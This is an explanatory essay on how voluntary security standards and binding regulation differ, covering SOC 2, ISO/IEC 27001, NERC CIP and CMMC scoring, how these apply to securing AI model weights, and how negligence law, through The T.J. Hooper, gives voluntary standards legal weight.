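# Voluntary Security Standards and Binding Security Regulation: How They Differ and What the Difference Means for AI Assurance

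## What makes a security standard voluntary or binding

A security standard is a published set of requirements for protecting an organisation's computers, data or buildings. Some organisations follow one by choice, or because a customer would not buy from them otherwise. Others follow one because a law requires it and a public authority can punish them if they don't. Banks, hospitals, power companies and nuclear plants have worked under one arrangement or the other for years. Companies that develop advanced AI are newer to these arrangements. They have mostly written their own security commitments, and the law backs only part of what they promise.

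A control is a single safeguard, such as requiring two forms of proof at login. A standard gathers many requirements into one document that an outsider can check an organisation against. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), for example, has 12 requirements for merchants, banks and payment processors that handle card data. A framework, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, leaves more of the decisions to its users. According to NTIA's *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024), a policy paper from the US Commerce Department, NIST's voluntary frameworks let each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so two firms can both follow one faithfully and end up with quite different security. Regulation is a requirement that law imposes and a public authority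 can enforce. For example, a US nuclear plant that breaks the security rules can lose its operating licence.

Organisations also differ in how they show that they meet a requirement. In self-attestation, an organisation vouches for its own compliance, as US defence contractors once did for the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. In certification, an outside body does so, such as an auditor who confirms that a company meets the international standard ISO/IEC 27001. Assurance is justified confidence based on an examination of the evidence by someone other than the claimant, such as a bank's confidence in a cloud supplier after an independent tester has tried to break in. A self-attestation alone therefore provides no assurance, while a certificate supports it only to the extent that the assessor examined the evidence.

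### Who writes the rules and what gives them force

The distinction between voluntary and binding standards combines two separate matters, who writes the requirements and what makes an organisation comply with them. Organisations may comply because of market pressure, a contract, a condition that a government attaches to its purchases, or a statute. Either matter can change without the other. An industry body wrote the standards for the electric grid, and federal law later added penalties for violating them. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) set 18 security goals for US plants holding dangerous chemicals, and these became unenforceable when the law that authorised them expired in 2023, although their wording had not changed.

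Five US regimes show the range.

| Regime | What it protects | Who writes the requirements | What compels obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Data that service companies hold for customers | American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | Market pressure: customers ask for the report |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | PCI Security Standards Council, an industry consortium | Contracts with banks and card networks |
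| FedRAMP | Federal data in commercial cloud services | Federal government | Condition of government purchase |
| NERC CIP | The bulk electric grid | North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, with federal approval | Statute: Energy Policy Act of 2005 |
| Nuclear security rules | Reactors and nuclear material | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Statute: Atomic Energy Act of 1954, through the operating licence |

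Only the last two are binding regulation in the strict sense, though a merchant that wants to take cards may see little practical difference. FedRAMP is harder to classify. No cloud company has to sell to federal agencies, but one that wants to must meet requirements the government wrote, and it loses the business if it falls short. The more of its revenue comes from those agencies, the less free that choice is. RAND has studied arrangements of this kind as possible models for AI, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) calls two of the designs it sketches "voluntary but binding".

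Who drafts a standard affects what it contains. Mitch and colleagues cite a federal review which found that the grid standards, drafted by the industry, did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommends. In the chemical sector, where the government wrote the cybersecurity guidance, the Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without reviewing or updating it, and some plants no longer found it relevant. One case of each kind is too few to show whether industry or government generally does better.

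### The four elements of a compliance regime

Even good written rules do not make anyone secure on their own. Mitch and colleagues compared US regimes covering chemicals, electricity, nuclear power, health records, payment cards and government contractors, and concluded that a working compliance regime needs four elements.

1. Leadership and institutional capacity: a body with the legal authority, the expertise and the staff to run the regime.
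2. Security requirements: the text that states what organisations must do or achieve.
3. Compliance verification: some way of finding out whether they did it, such as audits, mandatory reports, automated scans or signed self-attestations.
4. Enforcement mechanisms: consequences for those who did not.

Whether a security standard is binding in practice also depends on the capacity to administer it. FedRAMP's written requirements are demanding, but the programme struggled to process the growing number of cloud companies that applied, and some federal agencies responded by using services that had no authorisation.

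Enforcement takes three main forms. An authority can impose penalties, from fines to prison for people who deliberately mishandle classified information. It can withdraw something the organisation values, such as a licence, a certificate or eligibility for contracts. It can also publicise the failure. The US health department, for example, lists breaches of medical records that affect more than 500 people on a public website nicknamed the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues found that an organisation that fails usually gets a plan and a deadline for fixing the problem, and that overseers reserve heavier sanctions for serious, repeated or wilful violations.

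Private standards can also have all four elements. PCI DSS has a governing council, detailed requirements, outside scans and commercial consequences, although no statute backs it. A statute, meanwhile, can give a regulator authority but leave it with too few staff to check anything. It is therefore more useful to compare regimes by which of the four elements they have, and how strong each one is, than by whether they are "voluntary" overall.

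The evidence for the scheme is limited. Mitch and colleagues observed lower compliance and more frequent security gaps where one of the elements was weak, but they studied only a handful of cases, chosen for variety. They also found too little public data on the regulated firms' security performance to conclude which regimes produce the best security. Compliance is measurable, but the purpose of a regime is security, and a firm's compliance may not reflect how secure it is.

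### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed requirements

Requirements also differ in how much choice they leave the organisation, and this has little to do with whether they are binding. A prescriptive requirement specifies the safeguard and often how to install it. An outcome-based (or performance-based) requirement states the required result and leaves the method to the organisation. A risk-informed requirement varies with the level of risk. FedRAMP, for instance, sorts cloud services into low, moderate and high impact and requires more of the higher tiers.

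Mitch and colleagues illustrate the choice with a university building that holds high-risk chemicals for research. A prescriptive rule requiring a fence or wall at every such site would force the university to enclose large parts of an open campus. A requirement to secure the site against intruders would let the university control who enters that one building, which would probably protect the chemicals better and cost less.

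Prescriptive rules, such as a requirement to build a fence, leave less to argue about because an inspector can see whether a firm has complied. A security manager who worked under the detailed rules for classified information told Mitch and colleagues that their clarity made them easier to follow. Other interviewees complained that such rules were rigid and that some firms tick every box and assume they are therefore secure. Flexible requirements are less rigid, but a firm can use its discretion to do too little. Someone competent therefore has to judge whether each firm's security plan is good enough. That judgement is partly subjective, requires staff, and is hard to repeat across thousands of organisations. Small firms may also lack the people to write a credible plan. Some small health care providers, for example, had trouble completing the risk assessments that US medical privacy rules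 require.

Most regimes mix the types. CFATS's coverage was risk-informed, since it applied only to plants with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and its requirements for those plants were outcome-based. PCI DSS is largely prescriptive, but a merchant that cannot meet a requirement as written may use another safeguard if it can show that the safeguard achieves the same objective.

Nuclear security rules are among the most binding regulations, and how prescriptive they should be is now in dispute. The stated aim of NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June 2026 under a presidential executive order, is greater efficiency. NRC announced that several prescriptive rules would become performance-based and risk-informed, and its chairman promised less unnecessary burden "without compromising security". According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes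 security regulation changes*, the physical security changes extend to cybersecurity, access authorisation and training. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that plant owners could dramatically weaken their defences and that the purpose of the changes is to save them money. Both sides are predicting the effects of the proposal. If the commission reviews each owner's plan closely, flexibility may reduce safety only slightly; if it does not, the critics' fear looks reasonable. In either case, the rules would be just as binding as before.

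### Why firms may underinvest in security

A company that suffers a theft loses money, so it already has a reason to guard against one. The case for binding rules arises when much of the harm would fall on other people.

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious theft by one percentage point. If the theft would cost the company $500 million, the safeguard saves it $5 million a year on average, so a company that counts only its own losses will not buy it. If the theft would also cost outsiders $2 billion, the safeguard saves everyone combined $25 million a year on average and is worth having. A fine of just over $5 million a year for going without it would change the company's decision, provided the company is sure to be caught. If inspectors catch only half of offenders, the fine has to be twice as large, so verification and enforcement depend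 on each other.

More than 89 million people in the United States, for example, live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical plant, and the owners' accounts leave out the risk to most of them. Two other pressures can also leave security too weak. In a tightly connected industry, one careless member can bring down the rest, as a single utility can on a shared grid. And in a race, a firm that believes its rivals are skimping on security has a reason to skimp too, because caution would slow it down. Mitch and colleagues think AI developers may face this last pressure in particular. Some regimes serve purposes other than correcting a market. The rules for contractors who hold classified information are the government's terms for sharing its secrets.

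AI developers may do much to secure their systems without regulation, because they have valuable intellectual property and reputations to protect, and more money and technical skill than most regulated firms. How much they do depends on how large the harm to others would be relative to their own loss, and Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear or electric power, offers little precedent for estimating this. Economics shows that a developer's incentive to invest in security can fall short of what the public needs, but the size of that gap for AI is a matter of judgement. After taking public comments, NTIA favoured making some AI accountability measures mandatory in proportion to risk, and advised against relying entirely on voluntary best practice.

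### Model weights and RAND's five security levels

The asset at the centre of this debate is an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns from large amounts of data during training. They hold most of what the model can do, so whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using stolen weights costs far less. The thief needs the model's basic design, which may be inferable from the weights themselves, and computing power, which the report priced at under half a cent for roughly 750 words. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

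Several developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the safeguards it will apply when a model shows them. These frameworks are company policies, and a company can usually change its own. Many describe security in terms of the attackers the company expects to keep out, and RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, gave them a common scale.

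| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples from RAND's list of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making untargeted attempts | Two or more proofs at login; basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers; mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and the company's own insiders | Staff reach the weights only through a restricted interface; two independent security layers |
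| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative. RAND built them by sorting attackers into five categories by resources, listing 38 ways of stealing weights, and asking experts to score how feasible each method was for each category. It then assigned each safeguard to the lowest level at which the method it counters becomes a realistic threat, and made adjustments after further consultation. The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the report largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would hold against anyone, while others doubted that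 any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Reflecting this disagreement, RAND says a system at one of the first four levels can "likely" thwart the corresponding category of attacker, but defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

Each level has two parts, a goal (the attacker to stop) and a benchmark (the list of safeguards), and a developer can adopt one without the other. *Securing AI Model Weights* states that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. One developer, whose framework is quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, by which it means the goals and principles, not the concrete measures. This commitment is outcome-based, but nobody is appointed to judge whether the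 developer achieves the outcome.

The scale has spread anyway, and researchers use it to set technical targets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a method for moving a system from SL3 towards SL4 by increasing the time a covert theft would take from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five-step scheme to the know-how behind models, some of which a person can reveal in a short conversation.

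Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have drafted a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, spending years and up to $1 billion. They worked with security staff from AI developers and wrote the requirements as additions to NIST's existing catalogue of controls, so that organisations already using it would have less to change. For buildings, they borrowed from the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the building.

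## How compliance is measured under each kind of standard

Two companies can both truthfully call themselves audited even if one chose the systems, security controls and auditor and the other had little say in any of them. To judge an audit, a reader needs to know its scope (the systems, sites and period it covers), who chose the controls, who checked them and who paid for the check, what evidence the assessor examined, how long the result lasts, and what happens to a company that falls short. Under SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, which are voluntary, the company largely decides the scope and controls. It has much less choice under the electric grid's NERC CIP standards and the US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC).

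### SOC 2: an opinion on controls the company chose

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company, such as a payroll provider or a cloud host, for that company's customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In practice every report covers security, and the company's management decides whether to add other categories.

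The security category has 33 broad criteria. One requires the company to restrict access to its protected information, but none sets a password length or a deadline for installing software updates. Management decides which controls will satisfy each criterion, writes the description of the system that the report will cover, and signs an assertion that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable.

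The company then hires and pays an independent accounting firm to examine all this. Part of the auditor's job is to judge whether the controls management chose would meet the criteria if they worked. A competent auditor would not pass a company with no control over who logs in. But many different sets of controls can pass, and some are much stronger than others.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the description and design of the controls as of a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly between three months and a year. Suppose a company requires managers to review the list of people with system access every quarter. For a Type I report, the auditor can read the policy and confirm that the company has put it in place. For a Type II report covering a year, the auditor can ask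 for records of all four reviews, and two skipped reviews would be evidence that the control did not work consistently.

Some controls operate hundreds of times a year, so the auditor checks a sample. If 200 employees left during the period, the auditor might pick 25 and check when the company closed each person's account. Sampling usually catches common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If the company closed five of the 200 accounts late, a random sample of 25 would miss all five about half the time, and an attacker may need only one open account.

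The auditor's conclusion is an opinion, with no score or pass mark. An unqualified (or "clean") opinion means that the description was fair and the controls were suitable and, in a Type II report, worked in all material respects. A qualified opinion means the same except for a problem that the auditor specifies. If the problems are pervasive, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, and an auditor who could not get enough evidence declines to give any opinion. A Type II report also lists the tests and their results, including individual failures, which auditors call exceptions. If the auditor decides that an exception was minor or that another control made up for it, the opinion may not change, and a customer who reads only the opinion page will not learn about the exception.

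A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but it describes a period that has already ended. Customers usually want a new one every year, and companies cover the months in between with a "bridge letter", management's statement that nothing important has changed. The letter is a self-attestation, although companies often send it with the auditor's report. No authority fines a company for a qualified opinion, so customers decide how to respond. Companies normally share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement, so people who are not customers may never see it.

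### ISO/IEC 27001: a certificate for managing risk

ISO/IEC 27001 is mainly about how an organisation manages security risk, and only secondarily about particular safeguards. It requires an "information security management system", a set of policies, responsibilities and routines for finding risks, dealing with them and checking the results. The organisation chooses the system's scope, such as the whole company, one office or one product, but it must consider how whatever is in scope depends on anything outside that scope.

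Within the boundary, the organisation decides how much risk it will accept, assesses its risks, and picks controls for those it considers too large. It then checks its choices against a list of 93 controls in an annex to the standard, looking for anything it has overlooked. It records the results in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, with its reasons and whether each is in place, and justifies leaving out any of the 93. A company that writes no software can leave out the controls on secure coding, for example. An auditor can challenge a weak justification, but the organisation's management decides how much risk is tolerable.

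An organisation seeking certification hires and pays a certification body. The International Organization for Standardization, which co-publishes the standard, does not certify anyone itself. Ideally, the certification body is accredited by a national authority, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, that checks certifiers for competence and impartiality. Accreditation is optional, but the credibility of a certificate from an unaccredited certifier depends entirely on that certifier's reputation.

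In the initial audit, the certifier first reviews the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works in practice. If an organisation has many similar sites, the certifier may visit only some of them. The organisation must correct any serious breakdown, called a "major nonconformity", before it can get the certificate. For a minor nonconformity, it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it, so it may well have known weaknesses when it is certified.

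The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year to check part of the system and repeats the full audit before the certificate expires. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate, or narrow its scope, if the organisation stops conforming. Outsiders normally see one page, which gives the scope in a sentence or two and identifies the version of the Statement of Applicability. The statement itself usually stays private, so outsiders can learn that the organisation manages its risks in an orderly way but not which safeguards it has.

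The NIST Cybersecurity Framework has no certificate. An organisation uses it to write a "current profile" of the security outcomes it achieves and a "target profile" of those it wants, then works to close the gap between them. NIST does not check the profiles, and the organisation sets its own target. A company's announcement of "alignment" with the framework is a self-attestation, even if a consultant helped, because the framework has no agreed pass mark.

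### NERC CIP: auditors the utility cannot choose

An electric utility has less freedom over scope. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards start with fixed thresholds for sorting control systems into high, medium and low impact. For example, shared control systems count as medium impact if their failure could disrupt 1,500 megawatts of generation at one plant within 15 minutes. The utility sorts its own systems, but an auditor can check its work against the thresholds.

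The standards also specify which controls are required, with more for the higher categories. Some requirements are specific. For the more important systems, a utility must look for new security patches at least every 35 days and end a dismissed employee's physical and remote access within 24 hours. Other requirements set an objective and let the utility write its own plan for meeting it.

Six regional organisations carry out the audits for NERC, funded by industry-wide charges that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. A utility cannot switch to a different auditor, so the regional organisations don't risk losing clients over unfavourable findings, as an accounting firm may if it gives too many qualified opinions. They audit the operators with the most influence over the transmission grid at least every three years and schedule audits of the others according to risk.

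The auditors pick the samples, and the utility must show with records that it complied throughout the period since its last audit. The patching rule requires about 31 separate cycles over three years, and a missing record can count against the utility even if its staff did the work. The auditors list any possible violations but don't issue a certificate.

The consequences of a violation depend on how much the requirement matters to the grid and how badly the utility broke it. The utility must fix the problem and take steps to prevent a repeat, and minor cases often end there. In serious cases, the regional organisation or NERC proposes a penalty, which the federal commission can review. The law capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the cap above $1.5 million. In 2019 NERC filed a $10 million settlement covering 127 violations but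 withheld the utility's name for security reasons. The public can therefore learn less about a particular company under a binding regime than under a voluntary one that issues certificates.

### CMMC Level 2: a score out of 110

Like FedRAMP, CMMC binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, in this case those that want defence contracts. But it is a federal regulation, Part 170 of Title 32, and contractors can't negotiate its contents. The eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the government's online copy of the regulation, dates the rule to October 2024, more than four years after the defence department announced the programme. CMMC has three levels, the first of which covers basic protection of federal contract information. Level 2 protects "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, such as technical drawings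 of a weapon part. According to SecurityWeek, Level 3 adds 24 requirements meant to counter advanced attackers, and government assessors check compliance every three years.

At Level 2, the scope includes any computer that stores, processes or transmits the information, and the tools that protect those computers. A contractor can shrink the scope by keeping the drawings on a small separate network, but it can't leave out a machine that holds them. The controls are the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2. A contractor that wants to substitute another safeguard for one of them needs a ruling from the department's chief information officer.

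Under the regulation, contractors assess themselves for some contracts. For others, they hire a private firm authorised under the programme, known as a CMMC third-party assessor organisation (C3PAO). The department puts the cost at about $105,000 an assessment. Third-party assessors would also do the periodic audits in two of the three compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues sketch for AI developers. The third regime, which would need an act of Congress, adds in-person inspections and penetration tests by the government.

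The assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests systems against 320 detailed objectives, several for most requirements. A contractor that misses one objective fails the whole requirement. The eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* requires evidence to be in final form, so a draft policy doesn't count. However, a requirement can still count as met despite some gaps. These include permanent exceptions that the contractor has described in its security plan, such as old test equipment that cannot run modern security software, and temporary deficiencies that it is visibly fixing. A requirement that doesn't apply also counts as met.

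The contractor starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it has not met:

- five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information
- three points if the gap has a specific and confined effect
- one point if the effect is limited or indirect.

The regulation lists 42 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. Two more allow partial credit. A contractor that uses multi-factor login only for remote and privileged users loses three points instead of five, as does one whose encryption works but lacks the required federal validation. The last requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because the assessor cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date plan. A contractor that met only this requirement would score minus 203.

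A contractor that meets every requirement receives a final status, which lasts three years if a senior official affirms continued compliance every year. One that falls somewhat short may receive a conditional status and put the missing items in a "plan of action and milestones", a dated list of repairs. It then has 180 days to finish them or the status lapses. A company cannot win a contract without a status at the level the contract requires.

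### The suspension of outside assessments

The department planned to introduce CMMC in phases. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, and Phase II, with outside assessments for many Level 2 contracts, was due a year later. On 13 July 2026 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase II and ordered a 60-day review. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and argued that the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Its *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) added that there were not enough assessors to do all the evaluations by November. The same shortage of capacity held back FedRAMP.

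The suspension did not change the 110 requirements. According to *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, a law firm's guide for contractors (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026), contractors must still assess themselves, post the score in a government database, make the yearly affirmation, and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department also kept "select government-led assessments". The guide cites government estimates that meeting the requirements costs a small business $148,200 in the first year and a larger one $543,400, and the suspension leaves those costs in place. It saves a small firm the $105,000 for the outside assessor, about two-fifths of the combined cost of compliance and assessment, but the outside assessment is what gave the government independent evidence.

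Lawyers disagree about whether a contracting office may still insist on an outside assessment. Fuentes and colleagues think it may, at the department's discretion under its Phase I authority. Pillsbury, another law firm, reads the suspension memo in *DoD CMMC Phase II* as allowing programme managers to specify only self-assessments. Pillsbury's reading fits better with a companion memo described by Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. That memo directs officials to remove third-party assessment requirements from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change. Until an official amends a contract, its old terms still apply.

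SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that by September the department had more than 1,100 responses from contractors, over half of them in favour of the pause. These companies would have paid for the assessments, so their support is unsurprising and is weak evidence about security. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wanted a programme that relied less on assessments at a single point in time. That is a fair criticism of CMMC, which allows up to three years between assessments with only a yearly affirmation in between. But it is a reason to check more often, and the department has for now reduced checks by outsiders.

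In late October the review's task force set out short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The pause was still in force in December, when a Florida assessment firm sued over it. The firm argues that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). The scoring rules in Part 170 cover self-assessments as well as outside ones, so contractors still have to use them.

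### A worked example: scoring 96 and failing

A hypothetical contractor makes aircraft parts and keeps military drawings on its engineering network. It meets 104 of the 110 requirements and misses these six.

| Requirement not met | Points lost | Can the contractor defer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan regularly for known vulnerabilities | 5 | No |
| Give users only the access their jobs need | 3 | No |
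| Identify unauthorised use of systems | 3 | No |
| Limit failed login attempts | 1 | Yes |
| Lock idle screens | 1 | Yes |
| Block the reuse of old passwords | 1 | Yes |

The contractor loses 5 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 14 points and scores 110 − 14 = 96. Section 170.21 of the regulation, which CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* reproduces, sets the conditions for conditional status. The score divided by the number of requirements must be at least 0.8, or 88 points out of 110. The contractor meets that minimum with 96 ÷ 110, or about 0.87.

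The contractor gets no status anyway, because the same section bars it from deferring any requirement worth more than one point, and it has three of those outstanding. The one exception, quoted in *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2025), lets a contractor defer the encryption requirement if it already encrypts the data but with a product that lacks federal validation, a gap worth three points. That exception wouldn't help here. Snodgrass also warns that some one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, can't be deferred either, because they belong to Level 1, where the regulation allows no deferrals. Login limits, screen locks and password reuse are not among them, so the contractor may defer all three.

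A company can therefore be rejected despite scoring higher than one that qualifies. A company that fails 22 deferrable one-point requirements scores 88 and receives conditional status, while one that fails only the vulnerability scan scores 105 and is rejected. Under the regulation, no number of smaller safeguards can compensate for failing the scan.

The aircraft-parts maker's quickest remedy is to fix the three serious gaps. That would raise its score to 107, and it could then take conditional status and use the 180 days to fix the rest. An outside assessor may re-evaluate a failed requirement up to ten business days after the active assessment ends, if the final report has not gone out. That may be enough time to start running a vulnerability scanner, but reorganising everyone's access rights could easily take longer.

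During the suspension, the contractor would generally do this scoring itself. The arithmetic is the same, but a company that fails has to record its own failure and give up the contract. The risk of a fraud claim over a false affirmation is a reason to be honest, but nobody routinely checks the score beforehand.

### How the same contractor could hold a clean SOC 2 report

Suppose the aircraft-parts maker also runs a website where airlines order spares and track deliveries. The airlines ask for a SOC 2 report. Management describes the system as the website, its database and the staff who run them, and lists the controls that protect it. Over the next year the auditor tests those controls, finds that they work, and issues an unqualified Type II opinion. All six CMMC failures are on the engineering network, which the description leaves out. The report is accurate, but it contains no evidence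 about the military drawings.

If the description included the engineering network, a clean report would be harder to get, but perhaps not impossible. No SOC 2 criterion mentions screen locks or password reuse, so management could leave both off its list. For vulnerabilities, it might offer an annual penetration test and a subscription to manufacturers' security alerts, and the auditor would have to decide whether that was enough. The missing limits on access would be the hardest to get past an auditor, because the criteria ask companies to consider giving people only the access they need. Even then, if the auditor found excessive access in a few sampled accounts, they might list the exceptions and still issue a clean opinion.

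Conversely, a contractor with a perfect SP 800-171 score of 110 could have untested backups and receive a qualified SOC 2 opinion on availability. NIST wrote SP 800-171 to keep information confidential, and very little in it concerns keeping a service running. An airline that depends on the website would learn more from the SOC 2 opinion than from the SP 800-171 score.

### A certificate that does not cover the training cluster

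Scope matters even more for an AI developer, because its most valuable asset may be on machines that its customers never use. Suppose a hypothetical company sells a chatbot to businesses that want to know whether their conversations are safe. Management therefore defines the SOC 2 system as the website, the customer database and the servers that run the finished model. The auditor samples staff departures, access reviews and software changes for that system over 12 months and gives a clean opinion.

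The company trains its models on a separate cluster in another data centre, where 300 researchers can read the weights. The auditor never asked for the cluster's access list because the cluster is outside the system description. The researchers could all be sharing one password, and the auditor's opinion would still be clean and correct. The cluster holds the same weights as the customer-facing servers, and a thief, who needs only one copy, will take it from wherever the protection is weakest. The cluster probably also holds the weights of the next, unreleased model.

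An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can have the same gap. If its scope reads "development and operation of the chatbot service", a reader might reasonably assume that this includes training, even if the company reasonably meant only the chatbot's software. To find out whether training is covered, the reader needs the full scope document and the Statement of Applicability, or at least a list of the sites the certifier visited.

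Suppliers can create another gap, because SOC 2 lets a developer that rents its servers leave the cloud provider's controls out of its report and refer readers to the provider's report instead. A customer then has to read both reports and check that no control is missing from both, since each company may assume that someone else performs it. For instance, the provider may secure the building but expect the developer to manage the passwords.

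The Cloud Security Alliance is an industry association that publishes security controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain a developer's SOC 2 or ISO reports and confirm that the audits covered training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. Auditors should also confirm that independent audits happen at least yearly and cover major changes, such as a new model architecture, and that independent auditors verified the fixes for earlier faults. The guidelines are voluntary, so these checks happen only if someone asks for them.

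The existing binding regimes would not fill the gap. CMMC covers systems that handle defence information and NERC CIP covers systems that support the power grid, so neither applies to a training cluster unconnected to defence information or the grid, however valuable its model weights are.

### What each result entitles a reader to believe

The table assumes that the reader has seen the result itself and knows its scope. A logo on a company's website supports much less.

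| Result | What a reader may believe | What a reader may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I, clean opinion | On one date, an independent accountant judged the design of the company's chosen controls suitable for the system it described | That the controls worked on any other day |
| SOC 2 Type II, clean opinion | Those controls worked in all material respects over a stated past period, judging partly by samples | That the auditor found no exceptions, or that systems outside the description are secure |
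| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate from an accredited certifier | The organisation has a working system for managing security risks within a stated boundary, and a certifier returns yearly | That any particular safeguard is in place, or that the risks management accepted are small |
| Statement of alignment with the NIST Cybersecurity Framework | The organisation reports having compared itself with the framework | That anyone else checked, or that it met a minimum |
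| CMMC Level 2, final status from self-assessment | The contractor has reported that it meets all 110 requirements, and a senior official has affirmed it | That an outsider examined the evidence |
| CMMC Level 2, final status from an outside assessor | An authorised firm found all 110 requirements met, allowing for documented exceptions, wherever the contractor handles the protected information | That this is still so up to three years later, or that the contractor's other networks are secure |
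| CMMC Level 2, conditional status | The score was at least 88, and none of the gaps is worth more than one point, with one exception for encryption | That the contractor has closed those gaps, for which it has 180 days |
| NERC CIP audit with no findings | Auditors whom the utility did not choose found no violation in the requirements and records they examined | That the utility had no violations elsewhere, or that its defences would stop a capable attacker |

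## How voluntary standards acquire legal force

No law obliges most companies to follow ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. But after a security breach, a judge may have to decide whether a company was careless, broke a contract or misled someone, and a published standard is an obvious benchmark. Legislatures have also begun to write such standards into statutes, sometimes requiring companies to follow them and sometimes rewarding companies that do. A standard's legal weight depends on the legal question, and often on which side has to prove whether the company met it.

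### Negligence: the tugs without radios

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. Common industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, so a defendant that followed it has an appealing defense. A well-known American ruling on the limits of that defense involved two tugboats.

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, for New York and New England, each towing three barges loaded with coal. A gale caught them off the New Jersey coast, and the last barge in each tow sank. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found that four other tugs with similar tows had set out the same afternoon and had all sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater before the storm. Three of their captains testified, and Coxe concluded that radio weather reports had persuaded them to stop. The radios on the *Hooper*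 and the *Montrose* belonged to the tugs' captains. The *Hooper*'s was practically useless, and the *Montrose*'s was home-made and in poor order. One of these two captains admitted that he would "quite likely" have sheltered if he had heard the reports, and the other said he certainly would have.

No statute required a radio on tugs of this kind. The federal radio law covered steamers carrying 50 or more people, except on short routes. Coxe found a duty anyway, because he thought the use of radio was almost universal among coastwise tugs. One captain had estimated that 90 per cent used it. On this reasoning, the tug owner lost because it had not met the custom of its own industry.

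On appeal, Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, also held the tug owner liable, but for a different reason. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces the passage that made the case famous. In it, Hand denied that there was any general custom of equipping tugs with radios. Only one company did so, and the others left the matter to their crews. He considered a suitable set cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection to the barges. Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent, but he added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

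Hand's remark about universal disregard went further than the case needed. Some tugs had radios, so he only had to say that their owners were right and the others were "too slack". Still, the opinion is clear that following custom is not a complete defence, and that a court decides what care requires.

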